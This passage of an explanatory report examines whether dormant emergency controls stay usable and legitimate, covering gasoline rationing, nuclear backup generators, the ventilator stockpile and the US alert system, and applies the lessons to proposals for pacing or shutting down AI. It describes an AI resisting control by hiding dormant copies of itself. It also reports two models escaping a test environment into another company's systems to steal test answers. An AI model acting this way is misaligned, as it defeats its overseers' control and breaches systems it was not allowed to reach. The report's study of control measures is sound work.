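# Whether Standby Emergency Controls over AI Infrastructure Stay Usable and Legitimate

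## What standby emergency controls are and how they fail

A standby emergency control is a legal power or technical capability that stays inactive within an everyday system until a crisis. Examples include the automatic trading halt on a stock exchange, the diesel generator that backs up a nuclear reactor, and the statute that lets a government take over supplies in a disaster. Much of the trouble with these controls arises because they aren't used until an emergency, so people can't find faults through routine use as they do with ordinary equipment.

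The term "standby emergency control" covers both powers and capabilities. A standby power is a legal authority that an official can invoke only when a stated emergency condition holds. A standby capability is the equipment, software and trained people that carry out the action. Activation is the real use of a control, whether by a person or an automatic trigger. A drill is a planned exercise of the whole chain from decision to effect. A power is useless without a capability, and so is a capability without a power. The United States had both problems with its gasoline rationing programme in the 1970s.

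### Coupons without a law, then a law without coupons

Around New Year 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, the federal energy chief William Simon ordered a three-month supply of ration coupons from the government's printers. Time reported that the Nixon administration had no statutory authority to ration gasoline. Congress had left for Christmas without passing the bill that would have granted it. Simon went ahead because preparation was so slow that rationing could not start before 1 March.

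A 1975 energy act required the executive branch to submit a rationing plan to Congress by June 1976. In *Department of Energy's Development of Contingency Plans*, a letter from Congress's audit office, Peach (1978) complained that almost two years after the deadline, no plan had arrived. A plan was before Congress by the summer of 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *House committee keeps gasoline-rationing bill alive* (1980) reported that the President's power to ration would take effect unless Congress disapproved it by 30 July.

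The machinery, however, did not exist. According to the Department of Energy's *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (1980), preparation would take at least 12 months after approval and funding, and mobilisation another 90 days. Counting from the end of July 1980, rationing could have begun in late October 1981 at the earliest. The notes in the U.S. Code show that the authority to ration ended on the same date as the authority under the Emergency Petroleum Allocation Act, and O'Donnell and Glassman (1981), in *After the EPAA*, give that Act's scheduled expiry as 30 September 1981. The power would have lapsed about four weeks before anyone could use it. (The chairman of the House Subcommittee on Energy and Power had raised this very possibility in the 1980 hearings.)

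### The activation chain

Each use of a standby control requires six steps. Someone or something must detect the emergency, decide that this control is the right response, get authorisation, send the instruction to whoever will carry it out, put the control into effect, and later reverse it.

For gasoline, detection meant measuring a 20 percent shortfall in petroleum supplies that lasted at least 30 days. The decision was difficult because, as the Department of Energy pointed out, there would be no shortage left to ration if pump prices had already risen enough to balance supply and demand. Authorisation depended on Congress, where either chamber could block the President's request under the version of the plan that the government published in the Federal Register in 1977. Transmission meant sending ration checks to vehicle owners, using a national registration file that the department had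 yet to build. The plan took effect when motorists exchanged those checks for coupons and handed the coupons over at the pump. Reversal meant winding up the rationing system, which the department described as a new currency with its own checking accounts.

If each of the six links works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 74 percent of the time (0.95 to the sixth power). Independence is an optimistic assumption in a crisis, when one power cut can disable both detection and transmission. The delays also add up, so a fast switch helps little if authorisation takes a week.

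### Four ways to fail

Decay is the loss of the ability to work through ageing, neglect, lost skills or changes in the surrounding system. Simon's coupons suffered most of these. About nine years after the printing, the economist Murray Rothbard, who opposed rationing in any form, wrote in Reason's *Viewpoint* column that 4.8 billion coupons were stored in huts at an Army depot in Colorado. He reported that the paper was deteriorating, the metal straps had broken and several million coupons were missing. The coupons needed constant guarding because their portrait of George Washington was close enough to the one on the dollar bill to fool change machines. They were obsolete before they rotted, since Peach's 1978 list of outstanding tasks already included designing new coupons with serial numbers. Preventing decay costs money every year. The Department of Energy estimated that its 1980 plan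 would cost $103 million to prepare and another $25 million to $39 million a year to maintain.

A well-maintained control can still fail when it is first activated, because real use exposes defects that drills missed. The department expected this too. It estimated that in the first quarter of rationing, as many as 10 million motorists might receive allotments they were not entitled to, and as many as 15 million people might not receive allotments they were entitled to.

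Mission creep is the use of a control for purposes beyond those for which it was approved. The pressure can start before the control exists. Many members of the public wrote to the department to propose rationing at once, as a long-term conservation measure, but the department refused and held that only a severe shortage could justify it. Scholars of technology use a near-synonym, function creep, which the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data system properly does. An essay from the AI Now Institute goes further and treats such creep as the normal way that algorithmic systems operate. That is probably too strong for a box of coupons but more plausible for software, where a new use may need only a new instruction.

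False activation is use of the control when no emergency exists, whether through error, fault or intrusion. Preventing it conflicts with fixing the other failures, because the obvious fixes for a control that is slow or has degraded from disuse (fewer approvals, more automation, more people able to trigger it) also make it easier to set off by mistake.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

How much of the chain to automate depends on the kind of emergency the designers have in mind. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two approaches, circuit-breakers and escalation. A circuit-breaker trips automatically when conditions pass a pre-set safe limit, and operators can reset it quickly once they have found the cause. Stock-market halts and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor work this way. In escalation, officials deliberately authorise a step, hold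 it until they have verified that the threat is gone, and move to a harsher one if it is not.

Gruetzemacher would use circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than humans can follow, where breaking the connection ends the problem, and escalation for an AI system that actively resists control. Such a system might hide dormant copies of itself on other devices and restart them when the restrictions lift, so a quick reset would not solve the problem.

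Emergency steps range from isolating one data centre, through shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, to cutting off power and production, which would probably harm billions of people. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit-breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic steps, because a false positive would itself be a catastrophe. For the other steps, the recommended default is to disconnect if the breaker itself is compromised. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when its control signal is missing, and fail-open if it keeps running. A fail-closed breaker is hard to disable without anyone noticing, but any broken cable could trigger it by mistake.

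To choose between the two responses, officials must know whether they face an accident or an adversary, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification largely outside the framework and concedes that the categories can overlap. The claim that circuit-breakers could be deployed now with little political opposition rests on analogies with markets, reactors and power grids, and those analogies don't establish what AI companies or their customers would accept.

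### Tests of usability and legitimacy

A control is usable if it works on demand within the time the emergency allows, which might be ninety days for a long oil shortage but is far shorter for a market crash. Legitimacy here means meeting five conditions that an outsider can check. The 1970s rationing plans are a reasonable example, although the entries below come from different versions of them.

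| Test | What to look for | Gasoline rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the needed time | Records of drills and activations, timed from detection to effect | About 15 months from approval at best; 90 days once prepared |
| Lawful basis | A law that names the power and its holder | The 1975 energy act |
| Limited purpose | A written trigger | A 20 percent shortfall for 30 days |
| Time limit | A sunset clause, which ends a power or order on a set date unless someone renews it | Nine months per activation (1977 version) |
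| Outside review | Someone other than the user can block or overturn it | Veto by either chamber of Congress (1977 version) |
| Remedy for error | Appeal, correction or compensation | Appeals procedure; local boards for hardship cases |

On paper the plan did well on legitimacy and badly on usability. The two can also conflict. A legislative veto delays action by days, while Gruetzemacher's rule keeps each escalation step in force until verification is complete, with no end date, which a sunset clause is meant to prevent. Courts, legislatures and the public may reject a lawful, limited and reviewable measure even if it passes all five tests, so their reactions count as separate evidence.

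### Keys, signatures and attestation

In a digital system the "transmit" link usually depends on cryptography, and the basic tool is the digital signature. A signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, called keys, then keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, software computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, from the US standards agency NIST, says a signature lets the recipient detect unauthorised changes, confirm who signed the file, and prove the signer's identity to a third party if the signer later denies signing.

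A signature does not prove that the contents are true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene, and someone who steals a private key can produce signatures that pass every check.

Attestation applies the same method to machines. A manufacturer puts a private key inside a chip, and on request the chip signs a statement about its identity, software or state. The request normally includes a fresh random number that the chip must also sign, so nobody can replay an old answer. Provenance tooling is the broader set of software and hardware that proves where a chip, a model or a media file came from and whether anyone altered it. Location verification uses signal travel times to check that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is, and can build on attestation.

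None of this is an emergency control by itself, but it could easily be made into one. If a device obeys only commands that carry a particular signature, whoever holds the private key controls the device. If a chip needs a newly signed licence every month to run at full speed, the key holder can slow it down by not issuing the next one. That would be a slowdown feature, a dormant function that could limit how fast or how much AI hardware or models run. It would also be fail-closed, so losing the key would slow the chip just as a deliberate order would.

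### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Its one request is that the US government back an international project to build the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The signatories fear that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They are requesting a standby control, because they want the option to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down now.

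The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. The letter followed a disclosure that two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

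Critics replied at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Steven Sinofsky, formerly of Microsoft, wrote that the companies "could just stop". The signatories' answer, given in the letter, is that any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to competitors. That is a reasonable answer for one company but a weaker one for all of them together. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he would like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Other critics suspect incumbents of seeking rules that keep rivals out. Congressman Ted Lieu connected the letter to a proposed AI kill-switch bill.

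People also disagree about how many of the necessary tools are missing. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, argues that Washington could already make American companies pace their development with almost no preparation, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. Its crudest option is a temporary pause, enforced for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. The finer-grained options need auditors inside the companies and reliable measurements of what models can do.

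Both positions can be right, since one concerns a national order and the other an international effort. The rationing plan is a poor guide to the national case in one respect, because Simon had to reach some 120 million drivers, while a pause order would go to a handful of firms. The missing capability would show in checking that the firms complied, at home and then abroad.

### The choice of cases

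Each of the ten cases below involves a control that sits, or would sit, dormant inside a system in daily use. Seven come from outside AI and have a public record of activations, tests or audits. They were chosen to differ in who or what acts (a machine, a company or an official) and how quickly they must act. The other three are the AI controls closest to the letter's request: a government order that took two models offline in June 2026, the shutdown laws proposed in Washington and London, and limits that engineers could build into chip-tracking and provenance software.

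Ten chosen cases cannot establish a failure rate. Public failures tend to produce inquiries and lawsuits, while controls that work quietly or stay secret leave few records, so any collection drawn from public records probably overrepresents failures. Ten cases are also too few to isolate causes, because controls such as a ventilator stockpile and a trading halt differ in law, money and technology all at once. Of the three AI cases, only the June 2026 order involves a real activation, and none of the seven older controls ever had to stop an AI system that was working against it.

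## Nuclear backup generators and the US ventilator stockpile

The first case compares the diesel generators that back up US nuclear reactors with the ventilators in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal store of medicines and medical equipment. Plant operators must test the generators on a fixed schedule, but maintenance of the ventilators stopped for about five months just before the coronavirus pandemic.

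### What the generators do

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying, so pumps must keep cooling water moving for days afterwards. Those pumps normally run on electricity from the grid. If the grid fails, emergency diesel generators, much like those at data centres, start automatically and power the safety equipment until the grid returns. A typical reactor has two to four and needs only one. The 94 operating US reactors rely on 234 of them, according to NRC OIG's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Use of Operating Experience* (2025). (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, licenses and inspects the plants, and OIG is its Office of Inspector General.)

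A nuclear plant is in a station blackout when it loses both the grid and its own generators. Batteries and steam-driven pumps can keep the fuel cool for some hours, but the NRC warns that a blackout that outlasts them could damage the core. The NRC took up the problem because generators at operating plants kept failing to start or run, according to its *Item A-44*. The resulting 1988 rule, eCFR's *§ 50.63 Loss of all alternating current power*, requires each plant to be able to withstand a blackout for a specified time and then recover. That time depends partly on how many generators the plant has and how reliable they are, so a plant with less reliable generators has to prepare for a longer blackout.

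According to NRC guidance, federal design criteria also require periodic testing. Under a typical licence, operators start each generator every month and run it under load for at least an hour. Twice a year they check that it can reach full speed and voltage within about ten seconds. During refuelling, every 18 to 24 months, they simulate a loss of grid power and run each generator for 24 hours. About once a decade they start a reactor's generators simultaneously to look for faults that link them. Operators also commit to a reliability target of 95 percent of attempts at some plants and 97.5 percent at others.

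### Hidden faults and the test interval

Reliability engineers have a standard formula for faults, such as a drained battery or a dried-out seal, that stay hidden until someone tries to start the machine.

Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults arise and τ the time between tests. Suppose each test finds any fault and staff repair it at once. The chance of a fault during one interval is then about λτ. A fault is equally likely to arise at any time between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The average unavailability, the share of time the machine would fail if someone needed it, is therefore about λτ/2.

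Take an imaginary machine that develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average, so that λ is 0.1 a year. With monthly tests, the average unavailability is 0.1 × 1/12 ÷ 2, or about 0.4 percent. For ten years without a test the shortcut would give 50 percent, which is too high, because over long intervals it counts new faults in machines that have already broken. The exact chance that the machine has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and averaging that over the interval gives 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ). These numbers are purely illustrative:

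| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Chance of failure at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| One year | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| Ten years | 37% | 63% |

The formula omits the downtime that testing itself can cause, since a generator may be unable to respond while staff are testing it. If each test takes the generator out of service for a time d, testing adds d/τ to the unavailability, and the total is lowest when τ = √(2d/λ). For the same hypothetical generator and five hours per test, the best interval is about 39 days. Daily tests would put it out of service for about a fifth of the time.

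Starting a large diesel engine also wears it, and people make mistakes when they take one apart. Nuclear Engineering International reported that inadequate instructions for reassembling a valve cap in a generator's lubricating-oil system led to damage at the Farley plant in Alabama in October 2023. The formula also doesn't cover a single cause that disables several machines at once, which is how most of the generators at Fukushima failed.

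### What the test records show

The Idaho National Laboratory analyses generator performance for the NRC. The 2024 figures below come from *System Study* (Ma, 2025). Tests account for more than 95 percent of attempts to use the generators, so it matters whether they predict performance in an emergency. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) therefore separates out the occasions when a generator had to take over because the safety equipment it supplies had lost normal power.

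| Failure | All attempts, 2024 | Real losses of power, 2003–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not start | 8 in 3,828 starts (0.21%) | 0 in 597 starts |
| Started, but did not take load and run for an hour | 9 in 3,325 attempts (0.27%) | 1 in 347 attempts (0.29%) |
| Stopped after the first hour | 6 in 7,589 hours | 4 in 5,346 hours |

The two columns agree well. The perfect starting record in real emergencies is partly luck, since Ma would have expected about 1.3 failures in 597 starts, and a clean sheet would turn up about a quarter of the time. Taking the first two rows together, generators started and took load on about 99.5 percent of attempts in 2024, comfortably above the targets. (The 17 failures in those rows come to roughly 0.07 per generator per year, so the imaginary rate of 0.1 is not far off.)

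Planned work now makes generators unavailable more often than hidden faults do. In 2024 the average generator was out of service for testing or maintenance about 1.4 percent of the time, about seven times its chance of failing to start. Repairs during an emergency are unlikely to help much, because about 14 of every 15 failures could not be fixed quickly and half of the unplanned outages lasted more than about 15 hours.

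Generators are less likely to last through a long emergency. At the 2024 failure rate, a generator that had started would have about a 77 percent chance of running for two weeks without a breakdown. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, a National Renewable Energy Laboratory analysis, finds that a single well-maintained ordinary backup generator is only 80 percent likely to supply power throughout a two-week grid outage. The reliability measures in that analysis vary more than tenfold with the level of maintenance. Running a generator for an hour each month gives good evidence that it will start, but only weak evidence that it will run for two weeks.

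Some generators can also be much less reliable than the industry average. Seven generators from two rare makes failed 63 times in total, compared with about 21 failures expected from Ma's industry averages. Seven is a small sample and Ma doesn't explain the difference, although scarce spare parts and expertise are an obvious possible cause.

The NRC's inspectors also need oversight. The NRC's Office of the Inspector General found no continuous upward trend in minor generator violations between 2019 and 2024 and concluded that inspectors use past failures effectively. However, the official guidance for processing failure reports was out of date, staff were working from informal instruction sheets, and the NRC had not formally evaluated the programme since 2012. Operators also still miss problems. In 2025 the NRC issued a preliminary finding that the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey had not properly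 identified and corrected a water leak into a generator's lubricating oil.

Legitimacy is barely an issue for the backup generators because they have a legal basis and an outside inspector, and an accidental start wastes only some fuel.

### Shared causes and Fukushima

Spare machines help most when they fail independently. At the industry's average rates for 2020, a single generator has slightly less than a 5 percent chance of being out of service or failing during a 24-hour emergency. If failures were independent, a plant with two generators would lose both in about 1 in 440 emergencies, and a plant with four would lose all of them in about 1 in 190,000. Ma's models, which include shared causes and supporting equipment, give about 1 in 340 for designs in which one of two generators must work and 1 in 2,200 for designs with four or more. The extra generators therefore reduce the risk by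 a factor of about seven, instead of the several hundred expected if failures were independent.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect disables several machines that were supposed to back each other up. Generators at the same plant share a site, and often a main fuel tank, a source of cooling water and a maintenance crew.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and its emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the 13 emergency generators serving the six reactors could still supply power. The water submerged some generators and wrecked the seawater pumps that cooled others. Two air-cooled generators escaped serious damage but couldn't supply power because the flood had reached the switchgear that connected them to the reactors.

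The generator that survived belonged to reactor 6. It was air-cooled, so it did not need the seawater pumps, and it stood in a separate building on slightly higher ground, where its switchgear stayed dry. Operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe, while reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

Monthly tests could not have found this weakness, because the generators worked until the water came. Finding it required asking what a single flood could reach. American regulators had overlooked a similar risk. The NRC later acknowledged that its blackout rule assumed only one reactor on a site would lose power at a time. The agency began to reconsider the rule in *Station Blackout* (2012), a request for public comment. A 2019 rule required plants to keep portable equipment and plans for losing power at every reactor on the site.

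### Ventilators and masks in 2020

Congress first funded the stockpile in 1998, mainly as a defence against biological and chemical attack. It is meant to top up state and local supplies in an emergency. On 1 April 2020, when hospitals were short of ventilators, President Trump was assuring the states that the federal government had 10,000 in reserve. Another 2,109 were unavailable, according to The New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020).

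The cause was a contract dispute. Vyaire Medical had maintained some of the ventilators until its contract ran out in late August 2019. The government awarded a broader contract to another company, Agiliti, and Vyaire protested. Agiliti received a stop-work order before it had begun, and the $38 million job did not start until late January 2020. Agiliti's chief executive told the newspaper that he did not know who, if anyone, had been responsible for the machines in between.

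It is unclear how much damage the gap did. The New York Times could not establish whether the faults predated it. California found that 170 of the ventilators it received were broken, but federal officials replied that only the external batteries had problems. A Vyaire vice president said the company was not seeing machines that were "truly or fundamentally broken", but conceded that they had probably not been maintained. Some had been in storage for years or even decades, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *The government's secret ventilator stockpile is nowhere near enough*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which was in charge, expected to have the 2,109 ventilators ready by 30 April, which was late for New York.

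The mask shortage dated back to the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles. The government never replaced most of them, and in March 2020 the stockpile had about 12 million to distribute. The department's inspector general examined the response in *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS OIG, 2023). The government's 2017–2018 plan listed purchasing and restocking contracts for anthrax, smallpox, influenza and several other threats, but the list did not specifically include protective equipment.

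Staff successfully shipped about 90 percent of the relevant inventory to the states in three rounds between 11 and 24 March 2020, following a plan written for influenza. In the six-step chain from detection to reversal, the instruction got through, but there wasn't enough equipment to carry it out.

Scarcity also caused arguments over who got ventilators. Illinois asked for 4,000 and received 450, and Connecticut's governor complained that federal officials had diverted a shipment at the last moment. The government had clear legal authority to distribute the stock, but outsiders could not easily judge its decisions because officials had begun to treat the total number of ventilators as a security secret. Richard Branson, a respiratory therapist who had helped plan how to allocate the stockpile, told the Center for Public Integrity that he doubted national security was the real reason for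 the secrecy.

### Why the upkeep lapsed

Stockpile managers preferred to buy products that hospitals could not get commercially, and bought less of those they could. On a limited budget, this makes sense when preparing for an anthrax attack on one city, because nobody else will store the treatment, while masks can come from elsewhere in the country.

In a pandemic, however, everyone needs masks in the same month. American hospitals kept little in reserve because they relied on frequent deliveries, the states had no stockpiles of their own, and much of the manufacturing was abroad. All of these sources ran short at once for the same reason, a common-cause failure that the purchasing rule had made worse.

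The stockpile was also short of money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that it held most of the recommended types of product but often not in the recommended quantities, which officials blamed on budget limits. Congress had widened the stockpile's job from terrorism to all kinds of health emergency, and HHS OIG found that funding had not kept pace. The wider role was not mission creep, because Congress had approved it, but it left officials responsible for emergencies they could not afford to prepare for.

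The stockpile received much more money once the pandemic had begun. Healthcare Dive reported that $6.1 billion in pandemic relief went to stockpile supplies in fiscal years 2020 and 2021, compared with nearly $5 billion in ordinary funding over the seven years from 2015 to 2021. Elected officials predictably put off such spending, because skipping maintenance saves money in this year's budget and the harm comes in an emergency that another administration may have to handle. But tight budgets don't explain everything. The ventilators went without maintenance because of a contract dispute, even though the government was willing to pay.

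Nuclear operators face a more immediate penalty. Under the usual licence terms, a plant must shut down its reactor if a backup generator stays out of service beyond a set limit, and the reactor earns no revenue while it is off. The comparison is a little unfair because the stockpile has to cover many different threats and has no revenue to lose. The government could still have copied part of the arrangement by requiring regular public test results, or by forbidding a maintenance contract to end before its replacement began.

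More testing would have helped with the ventilators but not with the masks, because officials already knew about the mask shortage. Reviews after the 2009 pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had stressed the need for domestic manufacturing. In August 2019, Crimson Contagion, a four-day national exercise simulating an influenza pandemic, showed that protective equipment would run short and be hard to restock. HHS circulated the findings in January 2020, the month of the first reported American COVID-19 cases. The λτ/2 formula assumes that staff repair faults as soon as they find them, so it does not fit the mask shortage, which had been known for years but not fixed.

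### What has changed since

The stockpile grew quickly to about 120,000 ventilators after emergency production in 2020, according to a government figure cited by the Center for Health Security (2022). GAO also found large increases in ventilators and protective equipment, along with new stocks of testing supplies and the sedatives that ventilator patients need. All of the ventilators now need maintenance, so a lapse like the one in 2019 would affect many more of them.

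Management improved more slowly. HSToday reported that the yearly reviews that guide purchasing stopped during a reorganisation, and that officials completed none for fiscal years 2020 to 2022. In 2024 GAO concluded that HHS had still not fixed the problems states had when requesting supplies, according to Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* (2024). The federal website for inspector-general reports lists all six of HHS OIG's recommendations as open, including the first, to reduce the risk of relying on foreign suppliers and just-in-time deliveries.

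The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which runs the stockpile, is addressing shared causes of failure. It is mapping the factories that make medical products to identify which ones a hurricane might close and which others depend on them for ingredients. ASPR (2026) warns that extra production lines at one site may not help, because the same flood or power cut could stop them all.

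Responsibility for ordinary supplies is moving to the states. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* describes a federal programme, set up after an executive order in March 2025, that helps states, tribes and some cities build their own stores of commercially available equipment. The national stockpile concentrates on specialised products that are hard to buy elsewhere, according to ASPR's *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026). That is close to the purchasing rule that left it short of masks in 2020, and it will work better now only if the states keep their own stores full. Local stores would be closer to patients and less exposed to a single warehouse fire or contract dispute. But each state would have to pay for maintenance and replacements every year, and would face the same temptation to put them off.

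## The US national public alert system

The national alert system would let the president address the whole United States at once in an emergency. The federal government owns very little of this system, whereas it owned the ventilators it failed to maintain. The president's message would travel over the commercial phone networks and equipment belonging to about 26,000 broadcasters, cable operators and other companies. No president has ever used the system in a real emergency, so the evidence on whether it works comes from drills and two false alarms.

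### How a presidential alert travels

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sends national alerts, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) writes the rules for the companies that carry them. The alerts reach radio and television through the Emergency Alert System (EAS) and phones through Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA).

For a broadcast alert, FEMA sends a code over secure telephone lines to 77 "primary entry point" stations. These are mostly private radio stations, and together they reach more than 90 percent of the population, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). Each station opens a live audio channel to FEMA and broadcasts it. A second tier of stations monitors the first and repeats the message, and the remaining broadcasters and cable systems monitor the second tier. Engineers call this a daisy chain, and the FCC's *Strengthening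 the Emergency Alert System (EAS)* (2013) estimates that it can cover the country in about 40 seconds.

FEMA would also send the alert over the internet to a server that checks the sender's authority and passes the message to stations and phone companies. Cell towers then broadcast it to every compatible phone in range. Radio stations have to carry a national alert. Phone companies may choose whether to take part, but customers of those that do can't opt out of national alerts.

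The arrangement dates from the early Cold War. Before 1951 the government had no direct way to reach the public in an emergency. Commercial stations already had the audience, and in a catastrophe that cut off electricity, people could still listen on car and battery radios. Sharing equipment also keeps it in use, because the same system carries thousands of local alerts a year about storms, missing children and other emergencies. But FEMA can't maintain most of the chain itself, so it depends on FCC rules, volunteer committees in each state and the engineers at each station.

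### Why no president has used it

The law lets the president direct national alerts "at and for such times as he may determine". Unlike the gasoline rationing plan, it has no written trigger. In 2021 the FCC extended the ability to start an alert to FEMA's administrator and the president's designees.

The system was not used on 11 September 2001, the obvious occasion for it. Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, later explained the decision by pointing to "the ubiquitous media environment". Every major network was already covering the attacks live, and an alert would have interrupted that coverage. This is a reasonable defence, since the system's designers had in mind a disaster that had knocked out most other communications. But the system therefore matters most when power and phone lines are failing, and the national tests have all taken place on ordinary days.

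### The 2011 test

The first nationwide test of EAS took place on 9 November 2011, 48 years after the government set up EAS's predecessor, the Emergency Broadcast System. After two trial runs in Alaska, FEMA sent the live code reserved for the president, using only the broadcast daisy chain, in which stations relay the alert to one another. The FCC required every station to report what happened.

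By January 2013, only 61 percent of broadcasters and cable operators had filed a report, according to GAO's *Emergency Alerting* (2013). Of those, 82 percent had received the alert and 61 percent had relayed it to the stations that depended on them. The government could therefore confirm that only about half of all broadcasters and cable operators had received the alert, and that a little over a third had relayed it.

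The FCC concluded that the design was "basically sound", while GAO called its reliability questionable. The national average fits the FCC's conclusion better than the local results do, because failures near the top of the chain cut off whole regions. Three of the 63 entry stations then operating failed to pass the alert on. Nearly 90 percent of broadcasters in New Mexico, almost 70 percent in Alabama and all of those in American Samoa missed it.

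In Oregon, only 6 percent of stations received the alert. The state had no entry station, so its broadcasters relied on a public radio station in Portland that took its feed from a satellite channel. The sound was poor, and the station's equipment rejected the test's Washington, D.C., location code and cut the alert off partway through.

The sound was poor across the whole country because equipment at one entry station had played the message back to FEMA, which sent it out again on top of the original. FEMA had also shortened the test from three minutes to 30 seconds, because some cable systems could not display a notice that it was only a test, so deaf viewers might have taken it for a real emergency. One company then found that its equipment could not relay any alert shorter than 75 seconds. Some stations were following outdated instructions about which station to monitor. Of the 33 state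 plans GAO found on the FCC's website, three dated from the 1990s.

Stations had been running weekly and monthly tests for years without exposing these faults. Those tests used prerecorded local messages and never opened a live channel from FEMA through every tier. (The test-interval formula from the generator case assumes that a test finds every fault, which these could not do.)

### Did repeated testing help?

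Repairs were slow. The FCC did not adopt the main rule changes, including new alert codes, until 2015, as CommLawBlog's *From 2011 nationwide test, lessons learned lead to system tweaks* (2015) described. The second national test did not happen until 2016, though by 2023 there had been seven national tests.

| Test | Route | Received | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Broadcast only | 82% | 61% |
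| 2018 | Internet and broadcast | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| 2021 | Broadcast only | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | Internet and broadcast | 96.6% | 93.6% |

The 2018 figures come from TV Tech's *Nationwide EAS Test Results Reveal Strong TV/Cable Participation*, the 2021 figures from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2023 figures from TV Tech's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve*.

The drop in 2021 occurred mostly because FEMA left out the internet route, which made the test harder. The broadcast chain alone improved considerably between 2011 and 2021, although the two tests may have defined a successful relay differently. The combined system improved only slightly between 2018 and 2023. The FCC credited the 2023 result largely to the internet route, according to Inside Towers' *FCC Reports EAS Readiness Improving*. That result is encouraging for most emergencies, but it is weak evidence of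 how the system would perform in one that takes down the internet. Some old faults persisted. Six entry stations had audio trouble in 2021, and stations in several US territories did much worse than those in the states in 2023.

Phone alerts are harder to measure because a cell tower gets no signal back from the phones it reaches. The RAND Corporation surveyed more than 80,000 people within hours of the 2023 test and found that about 91 percent of adults with working phones had received the message. In *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?*, a podcast episode about the survey, Sutton and Bertola add that a third of adults said they had never heard of the phone alert system.

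The most recent national test took place on 17 November 2026. *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups* (Langan, 2026) relayed early reports that it had gone smoothly. The test did not include phones (FEMA, 2026). Stations have until 4 January 2027 to file detailed data, so there are no success rates yet. Federal law requires a national test at least every three years, and this one came three years and six weeks after the last.

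### The false alert of February 1971

On Saturday 20 February 1971, an operator at the National Emergency Warning Center in Colorado was due to send the weekly test by teletype to the country's radio and television stations, but he picked up the wrong punched tape. At 9:33 a.m. Eastern time, stations received an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting, along with that day's correct secret word, "hatefulness".

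Staff at each station were supposed to check the word against a list in a sealed envelope, interrupt their programmes and announce an emergency. Some did, including those at WOWO in Fort Wayne, Indiana, but most did not. Some never saw the message, some could not find the envelope or did not know what to do, and others assumed the message was a mistake because it had arrived at the usual time for a test. By one common estimate, only about a fifth of the stations that received the order followed the procedure fully.

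The centre's first attempts to cancel the alert lacked the separate code word for a cancellation, so stations could not tell whether they were genuine. It sent a valid cancellation, with the word "impish", at 10:13, 40 minutes after the alert. Afterwards the centre moved the live tapes, which had hung beside the test tape, into sealed envelopes in a cabinet.

The stations' disobedience spared most of the public a scare but showed that a real warning would probably have failed. Today's equipment interrupts programmes automatically, so a genuine alert is much more likely to get through, but a sceptical announcer no longer has a chance to stop a false one.

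### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

The Hawaii false alert also began as a drill. The state's emergency agency sent it under its own authority, so it was not a national alert, but it used the same broadcast and phone systems. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the FCC staff's preliminary account.

The agency had been rehearsing for a North Korean missile, often without telling staff in advance. That morning the night supervisor ran a surprise drill during the 8:00 shift change because responding then would be difficult. The incoming day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing night shift and was not in position to supervise.

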